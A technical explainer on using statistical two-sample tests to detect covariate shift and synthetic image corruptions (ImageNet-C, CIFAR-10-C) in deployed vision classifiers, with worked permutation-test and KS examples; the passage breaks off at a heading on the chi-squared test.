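# Detecting covariate shift and image corruptions in deployed vision models with statistical tests

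## What is covariate shift, and what does a statistical test decide about it?

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs to a predictive model while the relation between each input and its correct answer stays the same. For example, a camera above a road junction might feed images to a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, here car, truck, bicycle and empty road. Engineers train the classifier on clear images and validate it by measuring its accuracy on other labelled images from the same camera. Later, moisture gets behind the lens cover, and the images turn pale and lose contrast. A person would still call a truck in these images a truck, so the correct answers haven't changed. But the classifier still returns a class for every image, even though its accuracy was never measured on images like these.

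Nobody records the correct class of every vehicle passing the junction, so the operator can't see the accuracy fall. But the operator has the old and new pictures, and a statistical test can compare the two sets without labels.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the US road-safety agency's inquiry into the driver-assistance system in an estimated 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. The agency suspects that the system fails to detect its own degraded state and to warn the driver properly. In a further request for information, NHTSA asked Tesla about glare, fog and airborne dust, and mentioned nine crashes under investigation.

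### Three things that can change

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. Let $p$ be the distribution under which the engineers validated the model and $q$ the distribution in deployment. The joint distribution of images and labels factorises in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ describes which images occur and how often, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given image. In the second factorisation, $p(y)$ is the frequency of each class, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of images within a class.

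**Covariate shift** means that $q(x) \neq p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. The fogged lens is one example. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme one, in which a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of shift by adding a variable $z$ for the patient's real anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A new scanner changes $p(x \mid z)$ (acquisition shift), whereas an older group of patients changes $p(z)$ (population shift). *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts both as covariate shift.

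Covariate shift assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, which may not hold exactly when images are severely damaged. Suppose that fog turns every picture into the same grey rectangle, and that grey rectangles used to come only from an empty road at dawn. Some now come from scenes with trucks, so $p(y \mid x)$ has changed for those images. Researchers who corrupt images artificially to study shift tests usually ignore this change and keep the label of the clean original.

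**Label shift** means $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the model flags about the same share. In January it flags 5%. Since the model has not changed, the distribution of images must have. An outbreak would explain this, because it would raise the share of patients with pneumonia without changing how the disease looks on an X-ray.

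Label shift generally changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well, through Bayes' rule. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 5% of other patients. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 1.6% chance of having it. If 5% do, the chance is 46%, so the predicted probability for the same image should change.

**A change in the labelling rule**, often called concept shift, alters $p(y \mid x)$ and may leave $p(x)$ unchanged. For example, an eye clinic that grades diabetic damage to the retina from 0 to 4 might raise its threshold for referring patients from grade 2 to grade 3. The correct label for every grade 2 image would then change from "refer" to "don't refer", but the images would stay the same. Castro and colleagues cite differences in annotation policy between hospitals as a realistic cause, and see no clear remedy without fresh labels or assumptions about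 the change.

Whether covariate shift or label shift better describes a change depends partly on whether the image determines the label or the label determines the image. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by editing the image. Editing would not change a biopsy result, because the disease produces the look of the lesion, so label shift is a natural assumption. Editing could change a doctor's visual rating of "suspicious", because the rating is based on the image, which suggests covariate shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs (2025)* treats the choice between covariate and label shift as mostly a matter of this assumed causal direction. Real changes often involve both kinds of shift. For example, a hospital may start seeing different patients in the same month that it buys a scanner.

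### What unlabelled images can reveal

When the eye clinic changed its threshold, it kept the same cameras and saw the same kind of patients. The images therefore follow the same distribution before and after the change, and so does anything computed from them, including the deployed classifier's outputs. A procedure that uses only images will raise an alarm equally often in both periods. Its chance of detecting a pure change in $p(y \mid x)$ is thus no higher than its false alarm rate, and collecting more images does not raise it above that rate.

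Sometimes the labelling rule and the images change together. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking image data, gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. A test might well detect the new variant, but it would be detecting the change in $p(x)$, and the result would not show that the old labelling rule is wrong for these vehicles.

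Assumptions can supply some of the missing information. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled images if $p(x \mid y)$ has stayed fixed and a classifier separates the classes to some degree. The new $p(y \mid x)$ then follows from those frequencies. Unlabelled images can sometimes show that $p(x \mid y)$ has changed, but they cannot confirm that it has stayed fixed.

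Correctly detecting a change in $p(x)$ doesn't identify the type of shift, since a new scanner can change a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease. Roschewitz and colleagues try to distinguish the two by estimating the new disease prevalence, resampling the old images to match it and testing again. They attribute the shift to prevalence if the difference in image features disappears, and to a change in the images themselves if it persists.

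### The two-sample test

The test needs a *reference sample*, images known to represent the conditions under which the model was validated, and a *deployment window*, a batch of recently received images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses about the distributions behind them:

$$H_0: p(x) = q(x) \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p(x) \neq q(x).$$

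The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that nothing has changed. The test reduces the two sets of images to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be large when the sets differ. Two batches from an unchanged camera also differ a little, so interpreting the statistic requires knowing how large it gets by chance. The *p-value* is the probability, if $H_0$ is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that nothing has changed, because calculating that chance would also require knowing how often changes occur.

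The operator picks a significance level $\alpha$ in advance, commonly 0.05, and reports a shift when the p-value is at or below it. In a valid test, the *false alarm rate* (type I error), the probability of reporting a shift when there is none, is then at most $\alpha$. The *power* is the probability of reporting a shift when there is one. It depends on what changed, how strongly, in how many of the images, and on which measurements the test uses.

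Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that nothing changed. The window may have been too small, or the change may not affect the quantity being measured. Blur, for example, averages neighbouring pixels and leaves a picture's mean brightness almost unchanged, so a brightness test could keep missing that a camera has lost focus. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that for any method that compresses images to a few numbers, one can construct shifts that the compressed data do not show, though they expect such cases to be rare unless someone is trying to cause them. A test that detects nothing is reassuring only if the operator can name a change that matters and show that the test would probably have detected it. Rejecting the null hypothesis does not establish that accuracy has fallen.

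### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test obtains the p-value by shuffling. For example, if four reference images have brightness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four images from the fogged camera score 5, 6, 7 and 8, the means are 2.5 and 6.5. The statistic here is the absolute difference between the means, which is 4.

If nothing has changed, all $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways of dividing these eight scores into a reference and a window of four each were equally likely. The test recomputes the difference in means for each division and counts how many of these differences are at least as large as the observed one.

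| Difference in means | Number of splits | Splits at least this extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.114 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 14 | 0.200 |
| 2 or less | 56 | 24 to 70 | 0.343 to 1 |

Only the observed split and its mirror image, which has the bright scores in the reference group, give a difference of 4. The p-value is therefore $2/70 \approx 0.029$, so the test detects a shift at the 0.05 level.

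If the scores had been 1, 2, 3, 5 against 4, 6, 7, 8, with a single pair swapped, the p-value would have been 0.057 and the test would not have flagged a shift at the 0.05 level. With three images on each side there are only 20 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 and the test cannot flag a shift at the 0.05 level, however thick the fog.

For realistic samples nobody can list the splits; 500 images against 500 allow roughly $10^{299}$. One draws $M$ random shuffles instead. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the p-value for that case as

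$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}}{1 + M}.$$

The added 1s count the observed arrangement as one of the shuffles. Without them, the p-value could be exactly zero when nothing has changed, and the guarantee on false alarms would fail. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

The guarantee holds for any statistic, but the test's power depends heavily on which one is used. Suppose the test compares means, and the reference scores are 4, 4, 5, 5 while the window scores are 1, 1, 8, 8. Both means are 4.5, so the observed difference is zero. Every split of the pooled scores gives an absolute difference at least that large, so the p-value is 1. A statistic that measures the difference in spread would give a much smaller p-value.

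The permutation argument requires *exchangeability* under the null hypothesis, which means that if nothing has changed, the joint distribution of the pooled observations is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do some dependent ones. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias (2026)*, a paper on calibrating a different distance between samples, explains why exchangeability makes the test valid. Given the pooled observations, all assignments to the two groups are equally likely, so the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones (apart from ties), and it is in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

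Images often violate the assumption of exchangeability. In the mammography data of Roschewitz and colleagues, each examination consists of four similar pictures of the same patient, so they shuffled whole examinations to avoid extra false alarms. Neighbouring video frames cause the same problem. A small p-value is therefore strictly evidence against exchangeability, and a shift is one possible reason for it. Checking for exchangeability beforehand does not solve this. *DOMIC (2026)*, a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on one another, argues that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single run of data, and that a failure to reject it "carries no positive content".

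### Batches and single images

A two-sample test gives one result for a whole window of images. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method cannot decide whether any given image belongs to the old distribution. *Out-of-distribution detection* addresses that question by scoring each image for how unusual it is.

The shuffling argument also applies to a single new image. Angelopoulos and colleagues compare its score with the reference scores. The p-value is the fraction of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If the reference images have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, a new image of brightness 8 gets a p-value of $1/5 = 0.2$. A single new image can reach a p-value of 0.01 only if there are at least 99 reference images.

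A batch test and a single-image detector catch different faults. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a thin film on the lens raises every image by 0.2. A single-image detector set to flag the brightest 1% of normal images now flags about 1.7%, and hardly any individual picture looks odd. But the mean of 1,000 such images lies about 4.5 standard errors above the mean of 1,000 reference images, so a batch test will almost certainly report the shift. Suppose instead that the lens is clean but the shutter sticks once in 1,000 pictures, producing one image 10 standard deviations too dark. The batch mean moves by about a fifth of a standard error, too little for a test on means to detect, but a single-image detector that also flags unusually dark images will catch it at once.

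Batch tests therefore suit slow or widespread changes, such as an ageing sensor, a replaced scanner or a new season, which call for inspecting the equipment or collecting fresh labels. Single-image detection suits decisions about one picture, such as whether to withhold a prediction or pass a scan to a radiologist. It is also the only option when there is no time to collect a full window of images, as when low sun blinds a car's camera for two seconds. Rabanser and colleagues found that their batch tests had trouble detecting a shift when only 10% of the images in a window were altered, and suggested that outlier detection might work better there. DataEval recommends running both kinds of detector, because a batch can pass its test despite containing a few serious anomalies.

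## How are corrupted image datasets made and used?

Researchers make corrupted image datasets by using software to damage clean, labelled photographs. They choose the kind of damage, its strength and the share of images that receive it. This gives them a known shift that they can reproduce many times, which they need to measure a test's power. Real cameras rarely provide such a shift, because the time when moisture gets behind a lens usually isn't recorded, and bad weather may change the traffic in front of a road camera as well as the image quality.

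Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the standard corrupted image datasets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on damaged images, not to test methods for detecting shift. They made ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and small images of 32 by 32 pixels.

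### The corruptions and the files

Each corruption is a short program that takes a clean image and returns a damaged one. The benchmark has 15 main corruptions in four groups, and one extra corruption for each group.

| Group | Main corruptions | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
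| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelate, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Most of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. The elastic transform, which stretches or contracts small regions of the image, has no obvious physical cause.

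Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so each foggy image has its own cloud pattern. Frost varies less. In YAMLE, a Python library that adapts the published functions, the frost function overlays the image with a random crop from one of five photographs of ice. A sensitive shift test run on thousands of frosted images might partly detect the texture of those five photographs.

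The four extra corruptions are for development. Anyone who tunes a method on the 15 main corruptions and reports results on them will overestimate how well it handles new ones. The same applies to shift tests, so a researcher can use the extra corruptions to choose the representation and the statistic, and keep the main ones for the final measurement.

Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, not counting the extra corruptions. ImageNet-C is a set of JPEG files sorted by corruption, severity and class. CIFAR-10-C has one array file per corruption. According to its download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in each file are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the test set at severity 5. Counting from zero, photograph 17 at severity 3 is therefore image 20,017. All the corruptions share one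 label file.

### Gaussian noise and defocus blur, level by level

The Gaussian noise program scales pixel values to between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright) and adds an independent random number with mean zero to every colour value of every pixel. The severity sets the standard deviation of these numbers. The program then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

The defocus program replaces each pixel with an average over a disc around it, whose edge is slightly softened. The severity sets the disc's radius. The table lists the parameters in YAMLE's code and the number of pixels in the disc before softening.

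| Severity | Noise, ImageNet-C | Noise, CIFAR-10-C | Defocus radius, ImageNet-C | Pixels in disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 3 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 6 | 113 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 8 | 197 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 10 | 317 |

Clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1 matters at high severity. In a mid-grey area, about 0.5% of the values are clipped at severity 3 and about 19% at severity 5. A black area can only get brighter, and its average rises from 0 to about 0.15 at severity 5. So although the noise has mean zero, clipping makes it brighten dark images and darken bright ones. A test on mean brightness may therefore detect this noise, even though it tends to miss blur.

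The same severity level also corresponds to different corruption strengths in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Noise at severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C has the same standard deviation as noise at severity 1 in ImageNet-C. The defocus radii for CIFAR-10-C are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 pixels. At the first three levels the disc contains only the central pixel, so the softening step does all the blurring. At severity 1 each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours, so failing to detect this blur is only a minor failure for a test.

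### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise a classifier's results in one number. Let $E_{s,c}$ be its error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a fixed baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c.$$

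Here is an example with invented error rates, in percent, and only two corruptions.

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new classifier | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 400 |
| Brightness, new classifier | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 200 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 45 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 55 | 250 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5% for fog and 200/250 = 80% for brightness, so the mean corruption error (mCE) is 71.25%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes on brightened images than on foggy ones, but its corruption error is higher for brightness because AlexNet also makes fewer mistakes on brightened images.

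ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has an mCE of 76.7%. Much of its improvement over AlexNet comes from its lower error on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, so by this measure corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

The mCE measures a classifier's error and requires labels. It can't rank shift tests, and a corruption that severely reduces a classifier's accuracy isn't necessarily the easiest to detect.

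### What a severity number means

The five parameters for each corruption are constants that someone typed into the code. No common scale links them. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured what they amount to by applying the corruptions to 5,000 photographs and comparing each result with its original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

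$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared pixel error}}.$$

A lower PSNR means stronger damage, and a drop of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. At severity 3, frost had a PSNR of 9.7 dB and JPEG compression 26.7 dB, so the squared error from frost was roughly 50 times as large. From severity 1 to 5, the squared error grew about 15-fold for Gaussian noise but only about 2.5-fold for defocus blur.

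For some corruptions, the severity levels are not in order of strength. The elastic transform had a PSNR of 12.8 dB at severity 2 and 18.7 dB at severity 3, so level 3 is weaker. This is probably because YAMLE's code first skews the whole picture by moving three anchor points, by up to 20% of the image width at severity 2 but only 2% at severity 3. Saturate also changes abruptly after level 2, because its first two levels remove colour from the image and the other three add it.

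The ranking of corruptions by strength also depends on the measure. Becker and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares images by the internal features of a trained network. At severity 3, frost changed the pixels more than Gaussian noise did (9.7 against 15.8 dB, where lower is stronger), but Gaussian noise changed the features more (0.51 against 0.39 on LPIPS, where higher is stronger). Which corruption appears milder can therefore depend on whether a shift test uses pixels or features.

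Severity also does not indicate how much accuracy a particular model will lose. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), shot noise cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 80.1% to 56.3%, while the accuracy of DeiT, which has a different architecture, fell only from 84.6% to 75.4%.

Severity levels are more useful for comparing results within one corruption and one implementation. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) followed clean and corrupted images through the successive layers of several vision models and found that the two groups separated more clearly as severity rose. A curve of detection results across severities of defocus blur can therefore be meaningful. It is much less reliable to compare defocus blur and fog at severity 3 and conclude that a test is better at detecting fog. Results for corruptions with the same name may not be comparable either,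 since Becker and colleagues found that two published programs called "Gaussian blur" apply different strengths of blur at the same level.

Researchers disagree about which severity levels to use. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, chose severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, used severity 5 throughout. The objection to severity 5 is serious for a study of covariate shift, because $p(y \mid x)$ may change when the damage hides the object.

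### Later datasets and the gaps they fill

MNIST-C applies 15 corruptions to MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks classify clean MNIST almost perfectly, but they did much worse than people on the corrupted version. MNIST-C is useful for studying shift detection because it is small enough for a researcher to repeat an experiment thousands of times on an ordinary computer. Several of its corruptions, such as rotation, shear and zigzag lines drawn over the digit, have no counterpart among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

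Developers often train networks on artificially altered images, and some of those alterations look much like ImageNet-C corruptions, which inflates scores on that benchmark. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) therefore built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions that look unlike the original ones, including checkerboard patterns and sparkles. Researchers can also use it to check whether a shift test tuned on ImageNet-C has overfitted to that benchmark's corruptions.

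Kar, Yeo, Atanov and Zamir (2022) built 3D Common Corruptions because the original programs ignore the distance of objects from the camera. Real fog hides a distant truck before a near one, and an out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance. 3D Common Corruptions uses an estimate of the depth at each pixel to reproduce such effects.

Corruptions such as snow and frost make little sense for medical images. MedMNIST-C (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers 12 medical image collections and uses corruptions specific to each kind of image, such as air bubbles and stain deposits on microscope slides or dark corners in photographs of skin.

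*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) presents ImageNet-ES, a dataset of pictures taken with a physical camera rather than corrupted by software. The experimenters varied the room light, shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity, and the paper shows 56 variations for a single sample. The changes that developers usually simulate when training networks did not cover the resulting shifts.

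### How well synthetic damage stands for real damage

Agnihotri and colleagues tested many segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, to see whether those that did well on artificially corrupted images also did well on photographs taken in difficult conditions. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of photographs from similar streets in fog, rain and snow and at night.

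| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not photograph real shifts. This seems too strong. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation between models, and the match is poor for fog and night. Both poor matches are unsurprising given the published code. The brightness program only adds light, so it can't imitate night. The fog program overlays a random cloud pattern on the picture without accounting for distance, a fault that 3D Common Corruptions tries to fix.

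Becker and colleagues tested an object detector on 16 simulated failures of real cameras and their electronics. They found abrupt breakdowns that the usual corruption programs also represent badly.

All of this evidence concerns model accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether a shift test that needs 200 images to detect synthetic fog would also need 200 for real fog. It could need more or fewer. Synthetic noise has the same strength in every affected image, while real fog comes and goes within an hour, which should make the real shift harder to detect. But a fixed camera above a junction sees nearly the same scene all day, so its images vary far less than ImageNet's and a given amount of blur should stand out more. An operator would probably learn more by corrupting images from that camera than from a published ImageNet-C result.

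### From robustness benchmark to detection experiment

A robustness benchmark gives every image the same damage and counts the classifier's mistakes. A detection experiment ignores the labels, mixes damaged and clean images in a chosen proportion, and counts how often a test reports a shift. If $p$ is the distribution of clean images, $p_{c,s}$ that of images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $\pi$ the affected fraction, the deployment window comes from

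$$q = (1-\pi)\,p + \pi\,p_{c,s}.$$

With CIFAR-10-C, one experiment could run as follows.

1. Choose the clean reference, say 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set. Training images are a poor choice, because a classifier is often more confident on images it was trained on, and a test on its outputs could detect that difference instead.
2. Choose the corruption and severity, say defocus blur at severity 3.
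3. Choose the affected fraction and the window size. With 10% of 500 images, the window has 50 blurred images and 450 clean ones.
4. Draw the images at random, run the test, and record whether the p-value is at or below 0.05.
5. Repeat with fresh random draws, perhaps 1,000 times. The share of runs that report a shift estimates the power.
6. Do the same with an affected fraction of zero. Now the share of runs that report a shift estimates the false alarm rate, which should be about 5% or lower.

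The number of repetitions limits how precisely such an experiment can estimate a test's power and false alarm rate. If the true power is 50%, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and one from 1,000 runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. With 100 runs, an observed false alarm rate of 9% is weak evidence that a test is faulty.

Random drawing in step 4 matters because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and ImageNet-C stores them class by class. The first 1,000 files in a folder therefore cover only 20 of the 1,000 classes, and a test that compares them with a random reference will detect the difference in classes even if no image is blurred. It matters less whether the number of blurred images is fixed at 50 or each image is blurred with a probability of 10%. The second option is closer to a fault that occurs at random, but the number of blurred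 images then varies from window to window, typically by about 7 either way.

Published experiments have varied corruption severity, the fraction of images affected and sample size one at a time to show how detection depends on each. To study a continuous monitor, a researcher can feed it a stream that switches from clean to corrupted images at a known point.

Papers should report the exact corruption parameters they use. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a dataset in which half of the test images carry Gaussian noise with a "variance equal to 0.26". In the published code, 0.26 is the standard deviation at severity 4. A variance of 0.26 would mean a standard deviation of 0.51, well beyond severity 5. The wording may be a slip, but a reader who followed it literally would make the corruption much easier to detect.

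### The same photographs on both sides

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C consist of corrupted copies of existing photographs. If a researcher takes the first 1,000 clean test images as the reference and the first 1,000 images of the blur file as the window, both samples contain the same photographs. A two-sample test assumes that the samples were drawn independently, so it allows for chance differences in content that do not exist here.

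Suppose a corruption brightens every image by a small amount $\delta$, measured in standard deviations of brightness between images, and a test compares the mean brightness of 1,000 clean images with that of 1,000 corrupted ones. If the two sets contain different photographs, the difference in means has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$, and the test flags a shift when the difference exceeds about 0.088. If the corrupted set is made from the same photographs as the clean set, the observed difference is always exactly $\delta$.

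| Brightening $\delta$ | Power with separate photographs | Apparent power with shared photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% (false alarms) | 0% |
| 0.08 | 43% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 61% | 100% |

When the reference and corrupted samples share photographs, the test's power jumps instead of rising gradually. The measured power is wrong for a real camera both before and after the jump, because a real camera never photographs the same moment twice. Shared photographs can also cause errors in a test that trains a classifier to tell the samples apart. The classifier may memorise that a photograph of a cat belongs to the reference and then assign the blurred copy to the reference too.

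The remedy is to split the image numbers before choosing files. For each repetition, the experimenter shuffles the numbers 0 to 9,999, assigns the first 1,000 to the reference and the next 500 to the window, and only then chooses which 50 of those 500 to read from the blur file. This also keeps a photograph and its damaged copy from appearing in the same window. It limits sample size, however, because the reference and the window together can't exceed 10,000 images for CIFAR-10-C or 50,000 for ImageNet-C.

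### Resizing and re-encoding

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as "lightly compressed JPEGs", so, as they note, an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. ImageNet's original files are JPEGs too, but shrinking them to the usual 224 by 224 pixels blurs the pattern of 8 by 8 pixel blocks that JPEG compression leaves. ImageNet-C files were compressed after resizing, so their block pattern is still sharp. A test on fine image detail could therefore separate the two sets even if the corruption program had done nothing.

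JPEG compression can also change a classifier's accuracy significantly, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists most corruptions twice, once "in memory" and once "on disk".

Resizing can cause the same problem. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, offers a regenerated version of ImageNet-C, and its release notes record a fix to the file encoding and to the order of cropping and resizing. Two copies of nominally the same dataset can therefore differ, and if the reference comes from one copy and the window from the other, a sensitive test may report that difference as a shift.

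The project's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend the saved files over corruptions computed in memory, so that everyone evaluates on identical images. That is good advice for comparing classifiers, but for shift detection it is safer to start from the clean originals and put both samples, including any clean images in the window, through the same steps in the same order: resize, crop, corrupt (or not), compress, reload. CIFAR-10-C stores its images as plain arrays, which avoids the extra compression, but converting only one of the two samples to another format reintroduces a processing difference between them.

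A control run will reveal most mistakes of this kind. The researcher passes clean images through every step the corrupted images go through, with the corruption switched off, and tests them against the reference. If the test reports a shift in far more than 5% of the repetitions, it is detecting the file handling. The zero-fraction run in step 6 misses this fault if its clean window comes straight from the same files as the reference.

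## How do standard two-sample tests compare sets of images?

A test on mean brightness misses a change from reference scores of 4, 4, 5, 5 to window scores of 1, 1, 8, 8, because both sets average 4.5. A camera whose exposure control swings between too dark and too bright could produce such a window. Some other two-sample tests detect this change. The tests described here use fixed formulas and require no training. Each takes a list of numbers for every image, such as pixel values, network features or class probabilities, and returns a single statistic for the two sets.

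### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one variable at a time. Let $F_X(z)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $z$, and $F_Y(z)$ the same share for the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_z |F_X(z) - F_Y(z)|.$$

In the exposure example, none of the reference scores and half of the window scores are at or below 1, so the gap is 0.5. At 4, both shares are one half, so the gap is 0. At 5, the gap is 0.5 again. The largest gap is therefore $D = 0.5$. With four images on each side, this is weak evidence, because 54 of the 70 possible splits give a gap at least as large.

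For larger samples there is a formula for how large $D$ gets by chance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, quote Smirnov's result from 1939. If $m$ reference images and $n$ window images come from the same distribution, then for large samples

$$P\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{mn}{m+n}}\; D > x\right) \approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{j-1} e^{-2j^2x^2}.$$

At the usual significance levels, the first term is nearly the whole sum. Setting $2e^{-2x^2} = 0.05$ gives $x = 1.358$. With 100 images per sample, the square root is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, so the critical gap is $1.358/7.07 \approx 0.19$. This gap is the same for any continuous variable, whatever its distribution, so the operator doesn't need to run a permutation test.

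### Many variables and the Bonferroni correction

An image has many variables, and testing each of them makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests. With $K$ variables, the operator reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is at or below $\alpha/K$. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is $K \times \alpha/K = \alpha$. This limit holds regardless of how the variables depend on each other.

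The table gives the critical gaps for 100 images per sample. Ten variables could be the class probabilities of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 3,072 is the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The last column shows how far the mean of a bell-shaped variable must move for the two true curves to be separated by the critical gap.

| Variables | Level for each | Critical gap | Equivalent move of the mean |
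|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.49 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| 3,072 | 0.000016 | 0.342 | 0.89 standard deviations |

Testing 3,072 variables instead of ten makes the critical gap only about 40% larger. But the correction wastes power when variables are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. If all 3,072 variables were copies of one another, the actual false alarm rate would be 0.0016% instead of 5%.

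Shuffling can recover some of this power. The operator takes the largest KS gap over all variables as a single statistic, then repeatedly shuffles whole images between the samples and recomputes it. This preserves the dependence between pixels, so the cut-off adapts to it. About 999 shuffles are usually enough. Computing a separate permutation p-value for each variable and applying Bonferroni would take at least 61,439 shuffles, because fewer can't give a p-value as low as 0.05/3,072.

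Taking the worst variable can also cause false alarms when a variable changes for irrelevant reasons. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran KS tests on a table of e-commerce data in which some columns behaved like row identifiers. Those columns always differed between the reference and the current data, so the test flagged every segment, whether affected or not. The equivalent in images would be a clock or frame counter printed in the corner of every picture.

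### The chi-squared test on predicted classes

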